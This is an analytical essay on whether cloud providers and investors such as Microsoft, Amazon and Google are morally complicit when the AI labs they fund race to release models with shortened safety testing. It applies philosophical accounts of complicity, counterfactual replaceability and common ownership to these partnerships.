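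Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally. The principal commits the wrong directly, while the accomplice contributes to it through the principal. A woman who pays a hitman causes a death through him, but he is the killer. The help need not be necessary. Someone who lends a burglar tools that he then uses has contributed to the burglary, even if he could have got in without them. If he never uses them, the lender has only tried to be an accomplice.

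Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less for complicity than Kutz does. They hold that a company is complicit if it voluntarily contributes to another's wrong and knows, or could and should have known, both that it is contributing and that the act is wrong. It need not want the wrong to happen or join in committing it. They object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating and contributing. A householder who gives money to the Boy Scouts contributes to their project without joining the troop. A company that meets this low standard has a case to answer, but it may have a good defence.

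Suppose a hyperscaler keeps spare servers ready in case a lab's own servers fail on launch day, and the lab never needs them. For Gardner, the spare servers contributed nothing unless knowing about them made the lab bolder. Kutz replies in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that help is enough if it could have made a difference. Lepora and Goodin also count such help, because they judge an act by what one could reasonably expect beforehand. But the labs use most of the compute their partners supply, so the partners usually meet even Gardner's condition. The more important disagreement for these partners is over whether an accomplice has to join in the wrongdoing.

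### Three suppliers compared

Suppose a lab cuts six weeks from its safety tests to release a model before its rival. A power company sold electricity to the data centre where the lab trained the model. A cloud company rented the lab extra servers at list price. A partner built the data centre for the lab, owns a large stake in the lab and takes a share of its revenue.

Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act, how much it contributes and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as:

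blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The scores below are invented only to show how the formula works. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. All three companies contributed to the same wrong, so each gets the same badness score, 10.

| Supplier | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
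|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |

A company's responsibility depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the lab's act was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, its responsibility score is zero. The power company could not have learned about the tests, and the law may have required it to serve any customer who paid. The cloud company could have refused and might have read that the lab was in a hurry. The partner knew the lab well, but we assume it did not know that the lab had cut these tests.

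Contribution depends largely on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. A company's centrality is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by their probability, in which the company's help is necessary. If the lab had ten equally likely ways of getting extra servers and only one involved the cloud company, the company's centrality would be 0.1. The power company's centrality is much higher, because the data centre can't easily switch to another grid.

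The partner scores slightly higher still, because its help is harder to undo. A lab can stop renting a server next month, but a data centre built for it commits both companies for years. The partner's role in planning matters too. Lepora and Goodin describe two scientists working on a nuclear bomb. One helps to design the project, and the other does a technical job to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but their roles in the plan are very different. A partner that designs a data centre around a lab's next model helps to plan the model, though not necessarily the decision to shorten its tests.

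The partner scores low on shared purpose because it wants the model to sell but doesn't particularly want the tests cut. It would score higher if it had pressed for the earlier date.

The largest gap in blame, between the power company and the partner, comes mostly from responsibility. If the power company had known as much as the partner and been free to refuse, its responsibility score would be 0.5 and its blame would rise from 0 to 2.5. If the partner had known about the shortened tests and had a responsibility score of 1, its blame would double to 8. The cloud company differs from the partner more in contribution than in responsibility. Having the partner's responsibility score would raise its blame to only 0.5, while having the partner's contribution score would raise it to 1.2.

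Under the formula, a company that shared the lab's purpose but contributed nothing would still get some blame, although Lepora and Goodin deny that such a company is complicit. We should therefore apply the formula only to companies that meet their minimum standard for complicity.

Gardner's account offers no scores. It implies that all three companies made a causal contribution and differ in what they knew and intended, which he mostly leaves aside. Kutz's principle distinguishes the partner from the cloud company, because only the partner intended to act together with the lab. But the partner may have intended only to build and sell good models. One of Kutz's examples raises the same difficulty. Two men plan a bank robbery and recruit a driver, who knows it is a robbery but not that the target is a bank. They buy their gun from a dealer who should have checked the buyer's police record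 but didn't. The partner resembles the driver, who joined a project without knowing all of it, and the cloud company is more like the dealer.

The theories clearly disagree if the cloud company learns that the lab is cutting its tests and keeps renting it servers at list price. Lepora and Goodin would call the company complicit, but Kutz's principle doesn't cover it, because it still hasn't joined the lab in anything. Lepora and Goodin seem right. The people the lab endangers can object to help the company knowingly gave, and it would be strange to reply that the company was only selling a service.

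### Is computing power a neutral service?

A cloud company might reply that it is not complicit because it only sells a service. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) uses the term "neutral business assistance" for ordinary, apparently legitimate business that contributes to a crime. One of its examples is selling generic computer technology at market rates.

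A company may call its service neutral because the service has many uses or because it treats all customers alike. A cloud company that rents servers to anyone at the list price can make both claims, since the same servers can forecast the weather or train a frontier model. A company that partners with an AI developer can claim only that its machines have many uses, because it chose that developer as a customer, negotiated special terms and took a stake in the results.

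Treating customers alike is a good defence for a company that doesn't know which of them will do wrong. Open Casebook's *People v. Lauria* gives the example of gun sellers who know or suspect that some of their clients will use the guns for crimes. These sellers have reason to be careful with every buyer, but they don't know which buyers will commit crimes. The defence is weaker for a cloud company that partners with an AI developer, because it knows exactly who its customer is.

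Examples from the debate about arms makers weaken the defence that a product has many uses. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company. The modules go into ordinary consumer products, but the engineer has reason to believe that the company also puts them in land mines. Kutz holds him complicit despite the innocent uses. In another example, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so she can't plausibly see herself as having no part in it.

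Pauer-Studer objects that some people can easily see themselves that way because they are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job fits the rules and aims of the institution she works in. This test suits companies better, because we can check a company's description of itself against its contracts without guessing at anyone's state of mind. "We only rent out servers" accurately describes the cloud company, but not a company that builds data centres for one lab and takes a share of its revenue.

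The comparison with arms makers is limited because a land mine does harm when it works as intended, whereas most of what a frontier model does may be useful. The wrong in racing lies in how the lab prepares the model. A company that supplies the lab's computing power is therefore like a shipyard that builds ferries for a line that skips its lifeboat drills. The shipyard is complicit only if it knows about the skipped drills or is at fault for not knowing.

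Arms dealers often say that if they don't sell the weapons, someone else will, which Gardner finds a lame defence even when it is true. A dealer is responsible for his own deals, and his competitors' deals can justify them only if he sells in order to prevent theirs, which is rarely his reason. Whether other companies would have supplied the AI labs is a separate question from whether a supplier is responsible for its own deals.

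### What must a supplier know about a risk?

A company that supplies computing power rarely knows that a lab will cause harm. At most it knows of a risk, which the lab says is under control. But racing is wrong because it imposes that risk, so the supplier can be complicit without foreseeing a disaster. It need only know that the lab is racing, or be at fault for not finding out.

Suppose a bank lends a mining company money to raise a dam above a village, and the company says the dam is safe. The bank has no engineers, so it can usually accept that. But suppose the loan contract entitles the bank to the company's inspection reports, and the last three mention cracks. The bank can no longer rely on the company's word, because the reports are evidence against it and the company has an obvious reason to be optimistic. The dam will probably hold, but the bank is still at fault if it doesn't ask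 about the cracks.

Lepora and Goodin say a contributor should have known something if it could have found it out and the matter was worth the time and effort. A power company couldn't find out how a lab tests its models. A cloud company could ask, but it can't reasonably investigate thousands of customers. A partner has few labs to watch and a great deal invested in each, and it may have the access to their testing that the FTC staff described. But having a right to information doesn't mean the partner knows it, if nobody has used that right.

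A partner may also know all the facts and honestly believe that the benefits of moving quickly justify the risk. This belief partly excuses the partner, because even if racing is wrong, it doesn't follow that the partner should have known that. But the excuse is weaker than it seems, because a racing lab is moving too fast by its own standards, and a partner can see why that is troubling without having its own theory of AI risk.

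Kutz requires very little causal contribution for complicity, but he is cautious about relaxing the requirement that the helper know about the wrong. He sees strong arguments against making people criminal accomplices for recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of helping a wrong. He thinks that if the law should ever do so, it should be where the risk is very grave and the helper is well aware of it. He was writing about US government lawyers whose memos loosened the rules on interrogating prisoners after military lawyers had warned of the danger. He was considering criminal punishment, and we can reasonably blame a company on weaker grounds than we would need to convict it.

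### Does profiting from a wrong add to complicity?

Gardner distinguishes helping bring about a wrong from profiting from it afterwards. If a country builds its railways with slave labour, a multinational that later takes advantage of the cheap transport arguably does wrong by compounding the slavery. But it didn't help bring the slavery about, and Gardner warns that calling this complicity can be misleading.

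Lepora and Goodin's formula for complicity does not include profit, which seems right. Suppose two partners build identical data centres for a lab, one for a fixed fee and the other for a fifth of the lab's revenue. If both know the same things and the lab would behave the same way under either contract, earning more does not make the second partner more complicit.

Profit usually matters less directly. The partner with the revenue share has a reason to hope for an early launch, and so a reason not to ask about the tests. If that is why it doesn't ask, its ignorance is no excuse. If it actually wants an early launch, it shares more of the lab's purpose. We shouldn't assume that it wants one, since a part-owner may also fear that a bad launch would ruin its investment.

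Lepora and Goodin point out that condoning a wrong can help a wrongful practice continue. Even if a partner didn't contribute to a reckless launch, it may well contribute to the next one if it learns of the first, collects its share and renews the contract without complaint.

Profit can also create a duty without complicity. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has done nothing wrong, but he should still give it back. Similarly, a partner that gained from a reckless launch may owe something to the people the launch harmed, even if the partner had no reason to suspect the lab.

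### Must the lab actually do wrong?

Gardner holds that an accomplice's act must result in the principal committing the wrong, so there can be no accomplice without a wrong. Lepora and Goodin judge the contribution in advance, whether or not the wrong later occurs. Kutz leans toward their view. He discusses an American case from 1894 in which a judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man and telegraphed an operator not to deliver a warning to the victim. Kutz considers versions in which Tally's telegram never gets through, or the victim leaves town in time. Tally does the same thing in each version, and Kutz sees little reason to let him benefit from luck.

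The dispute matters less for the partners than one might expect, because racing wrongs the people it endangers even if no harm follows. So a partner can't defend itself by pointing out that no disaster has happened.

The accounts disagree when a partner encourages haste and the lab ignores it. Suppose a partner promises a lab more chips if it launches by June, but the lab finishes its tests first and launches in September. Gardner would say the partner isn't an accomplice, while Lepora and Goodin would look at what the partner could have expected when it made the promise. Either way, the partner was wrong to make a promise that it should have known might lead the lab to cut corners.

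### Does this make everyone complicit?

A frontier lab's caterer, cleaning company and payroll bank all help it to function, and all could have read that it is racing. If knowingly contributing is enough for complicity, they all seem complicit, as does every customer who pays for the lab's models. Philosophers take equally broad charges seriously. *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock, 2016) asks whether people in rich countries are complicit when they buy goods made in sweatshops, and *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) considers whether citizens of developed societies are complicit in harms such as climate change. But a charge this broad does little to distinguish Microsoft from the caterer.

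Under Kutz's principle, the caterer isn't complicit because it hasn't joined the lab's project. But the principle would also clear a cloud company that knew exactly what the lab was doing and kept renting it servers, which is too lenient.

Gardner thinks preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, but that people usually do more good by attending to their own conduct, because they understand and control it better. A caterer who tried to check a lab's safety tests would waste his time, so we have a reason to excuse him for not trying. That reason doesn't extend to a partner, which is better placed than almost anyone outside the lab to ask about the tests.

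Lepora and Goodin can accept that a great many people are complicit, because they think complicity comes in degrees and that being complicit may even be right on balance. The caterer's contribution is tiny, he has no duty to investigate, and his blame is close to zero. Mellema (2016) disagrees and argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. If he is right, we can't call the caterer an accomplice without blaming him, so we need a narrower definition of complicity.

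Lepora and Goodin's reply is the best of these, especially when combined with Gardner's explanation of why some suppliers have more reason to ask questions than others. It leaves no sharp line between innocent and guilty suppliers. A chip maker that decides which labs get scarce chips, for example, falls somewhere between the power company and the partner. But suppliers do differ by degrees, and a company can move along the scale. If the power company built a power station just for the lab, took shares as payment and saw the launch schedule, it could no longer say that it only sold electricity.

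## Would the labs have raced without these partners?

A partner can admit helping a lab race and still say that its help made no difference. The excuse is that if this partner had refused, another company would have supplied the same money and compute at about the same time and on similar terms. The lab would then have raced just as hard, so the partner is not to blame.

Market evidence can help show whether another company would have funded the labs if Microsoft, Google or Amazon had not. Whether that would excuse the partner is a separate moral question, and the answer could be no even if a replacement was certain. The excuse would also fail to the extent that a replacement would have changed the lab's behavior, for example by arriving a year later or insisting on longer safety tests.

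### How OpenAI changed suppliers

In its early years OpenAI changed suppliers easily. In 2016 it ran its research on AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found in the court filings. In late August, a month before the contract was due for renewal, Altman told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially on marketing. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft, mainly because he thought more highly of Nadella than of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. By November Azure was OpenAI's main cloud.

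Microsoft did refuse OpenAI the next year, which tested the excuse. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. In August 2017 Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter". He thought the publicity would help Azure, but he would not "take a complete bath" to get it. OpenAI took the project to Google instead. The refusal seems to have done OpenAI little harm, although GeekWire does not report how long the switch took or whether Google supplied everything OpenAI had wanted.

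Microsoft executives thought OpenAI could replace the company. In January 2018 one reported that he was struggling to find a sponsor at Microsoft for a larger deal, and that OpenAI's people had recently been in the area to visit Amazon. Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (interchangeable chips). He worried that if Microsoft said no, OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

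OpenAI stayed, and in 2019 Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. Amazon returned as a major supplier in November 2025 with a seven-year, $38 billion contract. OpenAI (2025) said it would start using Amazon's machines immediately and aimed to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026.

This history gives the excuse only limited support. Each time OpenAI replaced one of the three partners before 2019, it turned to another of the three. That is good evidence that Google could have stood in for Microsoft, but it tells us little about whether a company outside the group could have. The early deals were also small, and it is much easier to find someone to provide $50 million of computing than someone to invest $1 billion in a lab with nothing to sell.

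### "No one else was willing"

Nadella himself has given the strongest evidence against the excuse that another company would have taken Microsoft's place. He told the jury in May 2026 that he was proud Microsoft "took the risks when no one else was willing to sponsor" OpenAI, Luciano-Adams reports. If that is true, OpenAI could not have replaced Microsoft in 2019.

He had a reason to exaggerate, because Microsoft was a defendant and the claim helped to justify its large return. He also may not have known what Amazon or Google would have offered. And "no one" is too strong, because other investors supplied 15% of the capital under the 2019 agreement, or about $176 million if Microsoft's $1 billion was the other 85%.

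Still, he was probably close to the truth. Even Microsoft hesitated, because Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead, according to Nadella's deposition. Nadella said that he and Scott eventually pushed the investment through because they found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than the alternatives. Google was ahead in the field and had less need to fund another lab. Amazon was the most likely replacement, but no source found so far shows that it made an offer in 2019.

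The small number of possible suppliers also counts against the excuse. In *The real winners of the AI Race*, SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates large corporations, examined the 12 most valuable start-ups that make generative AI, using information up to mid-2025. It found that ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the data centres where they trained and ran their models, and that nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. From 2015 to 2024 the three companies spent about €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment.

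Start-ups found it hard to get enough computing power without Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Musk's xAI got chips with the help of his other companies and later built its own data centre in Memphis, but it also rented capacity from Amazon and Oracle. The German company Aleph Alpha built a modest data centre and rented more capacity from Oracle and two smaller providers. Hugging Face trained a model called Bloom on a French public supercomputer. SOMO concludes that such alternatives suit only "start-ups owned by the world's richest man" or smaller projects.

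SOMO wants regulators to restrain these companies, so it has a reason to emphasise their power, but its counts would be easy to check. The larger problem is that the counts show start-ups depended on the three companies as a group, whereas the excuse is about each company separately. A start-up that trains its models on Azure might have managed just as well on AWS.

SOMO also quotes Aleph Alpha's chief executive explaining why his company had stopped pursuing large models. He said the tech giants use AI to strengthen their existing businesses and do not need a return on the investment itself. Ordinary investors need that return, so a replacement investor without a cloud business would probably have offered OpenAI less.

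### Who could step in now?

OpenAI has far more choice of partners today. It trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable general model, at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. The two companies plan to add 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. Investors had doubted that Oracle could afford the expansion, but in November 2026 it raised $20 billion, half in stock and half in debt, and it says the OpenAI contract is now fully funded.

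CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out AI chips, also supplies OpenAI. CoreWeave (2026) reported that it had more than 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, twice as much as at the start of the year, and expected about $132.5 billion of revenue from signed contracts. But Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that the company has close to $47 billion of debt and lost $709 million in the quarter, and that its chief executive says waiting buyers would take all its capacity today. A lab that lost its main supplier could go to CoreWeave, but it would have to outbid those buyers or wait behind them.

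These partners' money would be easier to replace than their machines. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Without Amazon, OpenAI would still have had $60 billion. The announcement did not name Microsoft as an investor, but Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) lists it as a contributor to a $122 billion round in March, apparently the same round after it had grown. State funds are also interested. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025, it named MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, among the first funders.

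Anthropic would find its partners harder to replace. It has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from Musk's SpaceXAI. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that leaving the SpaceX capacity in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that with the roughly $131 billion it has on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it couldn't buy replacement chips if nobody had any to spare, and it relies on its partners for customers as well. The three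 cloud companies' platforms brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and neither CoreWeave nor SoftBank could quickly replace those sales.

Both labs would readily look for a replacement partner. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A partner's refusal could therefore slow the lab only by leaving it short of machines or money, and how long that shortage would last can be partly calculated.

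### How long would a refusal delay a lab?

Suppose a partner's refusal has probability *p* of delaying a lab by *d* months, and otherwise has no effect. The expected delay is *p* × *d* months. The figures here are invented because nobody knows the true values, but they reflect the change in the market since 2019.

In 2019 OpenAI needed $1 billion and had few places to get it. Suppose there was a 60% chance that going without a partner would have delayed it, and that the delay would have lasted 18 months. The expected delay is then 10.8 months. In 2026 OpenAI has several suppliers and many investors, though most of the chips are already taken. If we assume a 20% chance of a four-month delay, the expected delay is 0.8 months, or about 24 days.

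Refusing could also speed up the launch. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a less careful funder takes the partner's place and gets the lab to launch two months earlier than it otherwise would. That reduces the expected delay from refusing by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 months.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that refusing delays the lab | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Length of the delay | 18 months | 4 months |
| Expected delay | 10.8 months | 0.8 months |
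| Expected delay, allowing for a less careful funder | 10.2 months | 0.2 months |

The less careful funder hardly matters in 2019, but it removes most of the benefit of refusing in 2026. If this funder brought the launch forward by three months instead of two, the 2026 figure would be −0.1, and refusing would slightly speed up the race.

The result also changes if the partners refuse together. Suppose that in 2026 a joint refusal by all three would have a 0.8 chance of delaying OpenAI by a year. The expected delay would be 9.6 months, four times the 2.4 months we get by adding the expected delays from three separate refusals. Each partner could then truthfully say that its own refusal would delay OpenAI by less than a month on average, even though together the three could delay it by most of a year.

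A lab may do no extra safety testing while it waits for chips, and its rivals may use the delay to overtake it. So these figures probably overstate how much good a refusal would do.

Refusing to back OpenAI would have achieved the most in 2019, when OpenAI had no product on the market and Microsoft had little reason to expect a race. By 2026 the reasons to refuse are much stronger, but one company's refusal achieves much less. Microsoft can't excuse its 2019 decision by pointing to today's alternative sources of backing, partly because they did not exist then and partly because its investment helped to create them. Microsoft had largely paid for ChatGPT, whose success gave other investors a reason to fund AI labs.

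### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who takes a job developing weapons and says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover judges acts largely by their consequences, so he thinks it is morally important if the outcome really would be the same. But he warns that people are too quick to assume this, because they overlook side effects such as the example they set for others.

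In the partners' case, those side effects could be large because investors watch one another. If Microsoft had looked closely at OpenAI in 2019 and publicly declined to invest because it thought the lab would take too many risks, other investors might have hesitated or asked for safeguards. A company overlooks this influence if it asks only whether someone else would have signed the same contract.

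Glover also attacks a related excuse, that one's own share of a harm is too small to count. He imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each plainly does wrong. Suppose instead each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, yet they all still go hungry. Glover thinks it absurd that spreading the theft more evenly could make it innocent.

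In 2026, OpenAI buys computing from at least five companies, and each could say that losing it would hardly affect the lab. If that were a good excuse, a lab could clear all its suppliers of blame by having enough of them.

### When each supplier can plead the other

The excuse seems strongest when two companies each do enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips to cut its safety tests and launch early, and two cloud companies that know the plan each supply 100,000. Either could have refused without changing the launch date. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. If the excuse is valid, it clears both companies, and nobody outside the lab is to blame for helping with a launch that needed outside help.

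Derek Parfit discusses a starker case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Both clearly acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limits the group responsible to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which includes both gunmen but not a passer-by.

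His answer works well for the two cloud companies, since the launch would have failed if both had refused. It works less well when only one company supplied a lab, even if a competitor would have done so in its place. Microsoft's 2019 investment is an example if Amazon would otherwise have stepped in. We can't say that Microsoft's act belonged to a harmful set that included Amazon's, because Amazon did nothing.

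But we don't need Parfit's answer there. When one gunman fires and another stands by in case he misses, the first has killed the victim in the ordinary way. Likewise, the lab used Microsoft's money and machines, whatever Amazon might have done.

### George the chemist

In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined a case that resembles the problem of the less careful funder. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

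If only the consequences matter, George should clearly take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thinks this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do, and the fact that George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. Williams concludes that George would be right to refuse.

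The partners took the job, so they need the colleague's argument for taking it, not George's reason for refusing, which rests on convictions that a company probably doesn't have. The colleague's argument works only for someone who really is more careful than the replacement would be. George could use it if he went to the laboratory meaning to slow the work down and then did so, but not if he worked as eagerly as the other man would have.

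There is some evidence that Microsoft has been more careful than a replacement would be, since it helped set up the Deployment Safety Board. But the unapproved test in India and its executives' pressure for speed suggest that in 2022 it behaved more like the eager chemist than like George. There is too little evidence to make the same comparison for Amazon or Google, and nothing found so far suggests that Oracle or SoftBank would be less careful.

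### What the excuse is worth

A lorry driver asks a mechanic to disconnect his speed limiter, and the mechanic does it. If the mechanic runs the only garage for miles, he has done two things wrong. He has helped to put a dangerous lorry on the road, and he has passed up an easy chance to keep it off. If forty other garages nearby would have done the job, he could not have kept the lorry off the road, but he still helped to put it there.

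The mechanic with forty competitors therefore deserves less blame, though still a good deal. If we excuse him because refusing would have achieved nothing, we have to excuse all the others too, and the speed limiter protects nobody. And if he would have taken the money even if his had been the only garage, he was just lucky to have competitors, because he was willing to endanger people whether or not anyone else would.

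Microsoft has a weak case that OpenAI would have raced without it. By Nadella's account, Microsoft believed in 2019 that nobody else would fund OpenAI, and it invested anyway. He can't consistently claim credit for ChatGPT on that basis and also deny blame for the race by saying somebody else would have funded OpenAI. If OpenAI's racing was foreseeable in 2019, the claim that another funder would have stepped in is a poor excuse for Microsoft's first investment. Microsoft would do better to argue that the racing was not foreseeable.

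Replaceability matters more to what a partner should do now. A company deciding in 2026 whether to cut off a lab should consider whether that would delay the lab by ten months or a few days, because cutting it off has drawbacks and the company might do more good by other means. A small expected delay can justify continuing to supply the lab, but not without asking how it tests its models.

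## Does backing several rival labs increase the blame?

Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with both labs through Gemini. An investor with shares in two rivals may not care much which one wins, and might prefer that they compete less hard. But these investors also sell computing power, and labs competing hard buy a great deal of it.

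### Who holds what

The table gives the position when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, unless it states another date.

| Investor and lab | Stake | Paid | Promised | Lab's promised spending with the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, no votes | About $18 billion | Up to $20 billion more (April 2026) | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, no votes | About $33 billion | Up to $30 billion more (April 2026) | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
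| Microsoft in Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Indirect, through Azure |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | About $13.75 billion | None known | $250 billion (October 2025) |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Unclear | $15 billion at first (February 2026) | $35 billion more, on conditions | $38 billion (November 2025), plus $100 billion (February 2026) |

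Lichtenberg takes the figures for Amazon and Google from Anthropic's final prospectus. The April promises appear in wallstreet-online's *Google steckt bis zu 40 Milliarden Dollar mehr in Anthropic*, which reports that Google's $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting agreed targets. The companies announced the November 2025 terms and Amazon's terms with OpenAI. Nvidia makes the chips but does not run a large cloud business, so it is not a partner in the sense used here.

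The promised sums include some money that has already been paid. Amazon had put in $8 billion before 2026 and added $5 billion in April. Its total is $18 billion, so it has probably since paid about $5 billion of the further $20 billion it promised. Google's total includes about $10 billion of shares it bought at the IPO price. Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $16 billion on the same terms.

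The partners are also spending heavily on their own account. These are their planned capital budgets for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

| Partner | Own models | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | Gemini | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | MAI | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

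Microsoft, Google and Amazon together plan to spend nearly $600 billion, though not all of it on AI, since Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses. Microsoft's plan was $175 billion in July. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* attributes Microsoft's cut to outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late, and reports that the company expects its spending to speed up again.

### Does the cloud company win whoever wins?

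The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that backing several rival labs does increase the blame. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) points out that the quickest way to profit from AI is to sell cloud services. Cloud companies earn money when a model is trained and each time a chatbot answers a question. They can charge more if computing power stays scarce. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce and people ask for more of them, as Nadella predicted in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Even if demand collapsed, the cloud companies could put some of their data centres to other uses and cancel some of their leases. AI Now concludes that "the house always wins", and that the cloud companies therefore have a reason to increase demand for AI whatever happens.

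If that is right, a partner profits from the total computing the labs buy, and a race increases that total. Two labs that each train a model to do the same job need two training runs, where a single lab would need one.

Recent results support part of the argument. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business and by 48% at Azure. But *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the year to September, mainly because of its capital spending. AI Now itself admits that data centres built for AI chips are harder to convert than ordinary ones, so if demand fell sharply, Amazon would be left with buildings and chips it could not easily use. That risk weakens the claim that the cloud companies can't lose but strengthens the claim about their motives, because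 a company with that much to lose has a strong reason to keep demand growing.

AI Now's argument also needs updating for the rise in Anthropic's value. At the IPO price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion, $143 billion more than Amazon had paid. That gain is larger than all the cloud spending Anthropic has promised Amazon over ten years, most of which will go toward Amazon's costs. Google's gain of about $114 billion is only slightly less than the $121.3 billion Anthropic has promised it. These are paper gains and could disappear. While they last, Amazon benefits whichever lab comes first, but it benefits far more if Anthropic does well.

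### When does a partner gain from the race itself?

Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of each of two labs and sells computing to both. Each lab spends an extra $5 billion on that computing to reach the same customers first. If the extra spending only decides which lab gets there first, the labs' owners together lose $10 billion, including $1.5 billion for the cloud company. But if the cloud company keeps 30% of the price as profit, it earns $3 billion from the sales and comes out $1.5 billion ahead.

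If the company owned half of each lab, it would lose $5 billion as an owner and earn $3 billion as a supplier, so it would want the labs to stop. In general, a partner gains from this rivalry when its profit margin on computing is larger than its share of the labs. But if the labs buy only half of the extra computing from it, a partner with a 30% margin earns only 15% of what they spend, and the company in the first example breaks even.

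The partners' margins on these contracts are not public, so we can't say which side of the line each partner is on. But the line helps explain why owning a small part of several labs is different from owning most of each one. A small shareholder that is also a large supplier has the strongest interest in the labs competing.

Cloud companies gain when labs buy more computing, but that doesn't give them an interest in less safety. A lab that cuts six weeks of tests may buy slightly less computing, because tests use computing too. A cloud company would profit from two labs that trained enormous models and tested them thoroughly. A serious accident could lead customers or governments to turn against AI, which would leave the data centres idle. The cloud companies profit from the size of the race and not directly from its recklessness, although the same rivalry tends to produce both.

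### Could shared ownership slow the labs down?

Economists who study common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, worry that it weakens competition, which is nearly the opposite of fueling a race. If a fund owns 5% of each of two airlines, it gains nothing when one of them takes passengers from the other by cutting fares. It would earn more if both kept their fares high.

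"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, looked for this effect in American air fares from 2001 to 2014. It compared changes in fares on each route with changes in how much the same investors owned the airlines flying it. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. One test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival investment company, Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others for reasons that had little to do with air travel.

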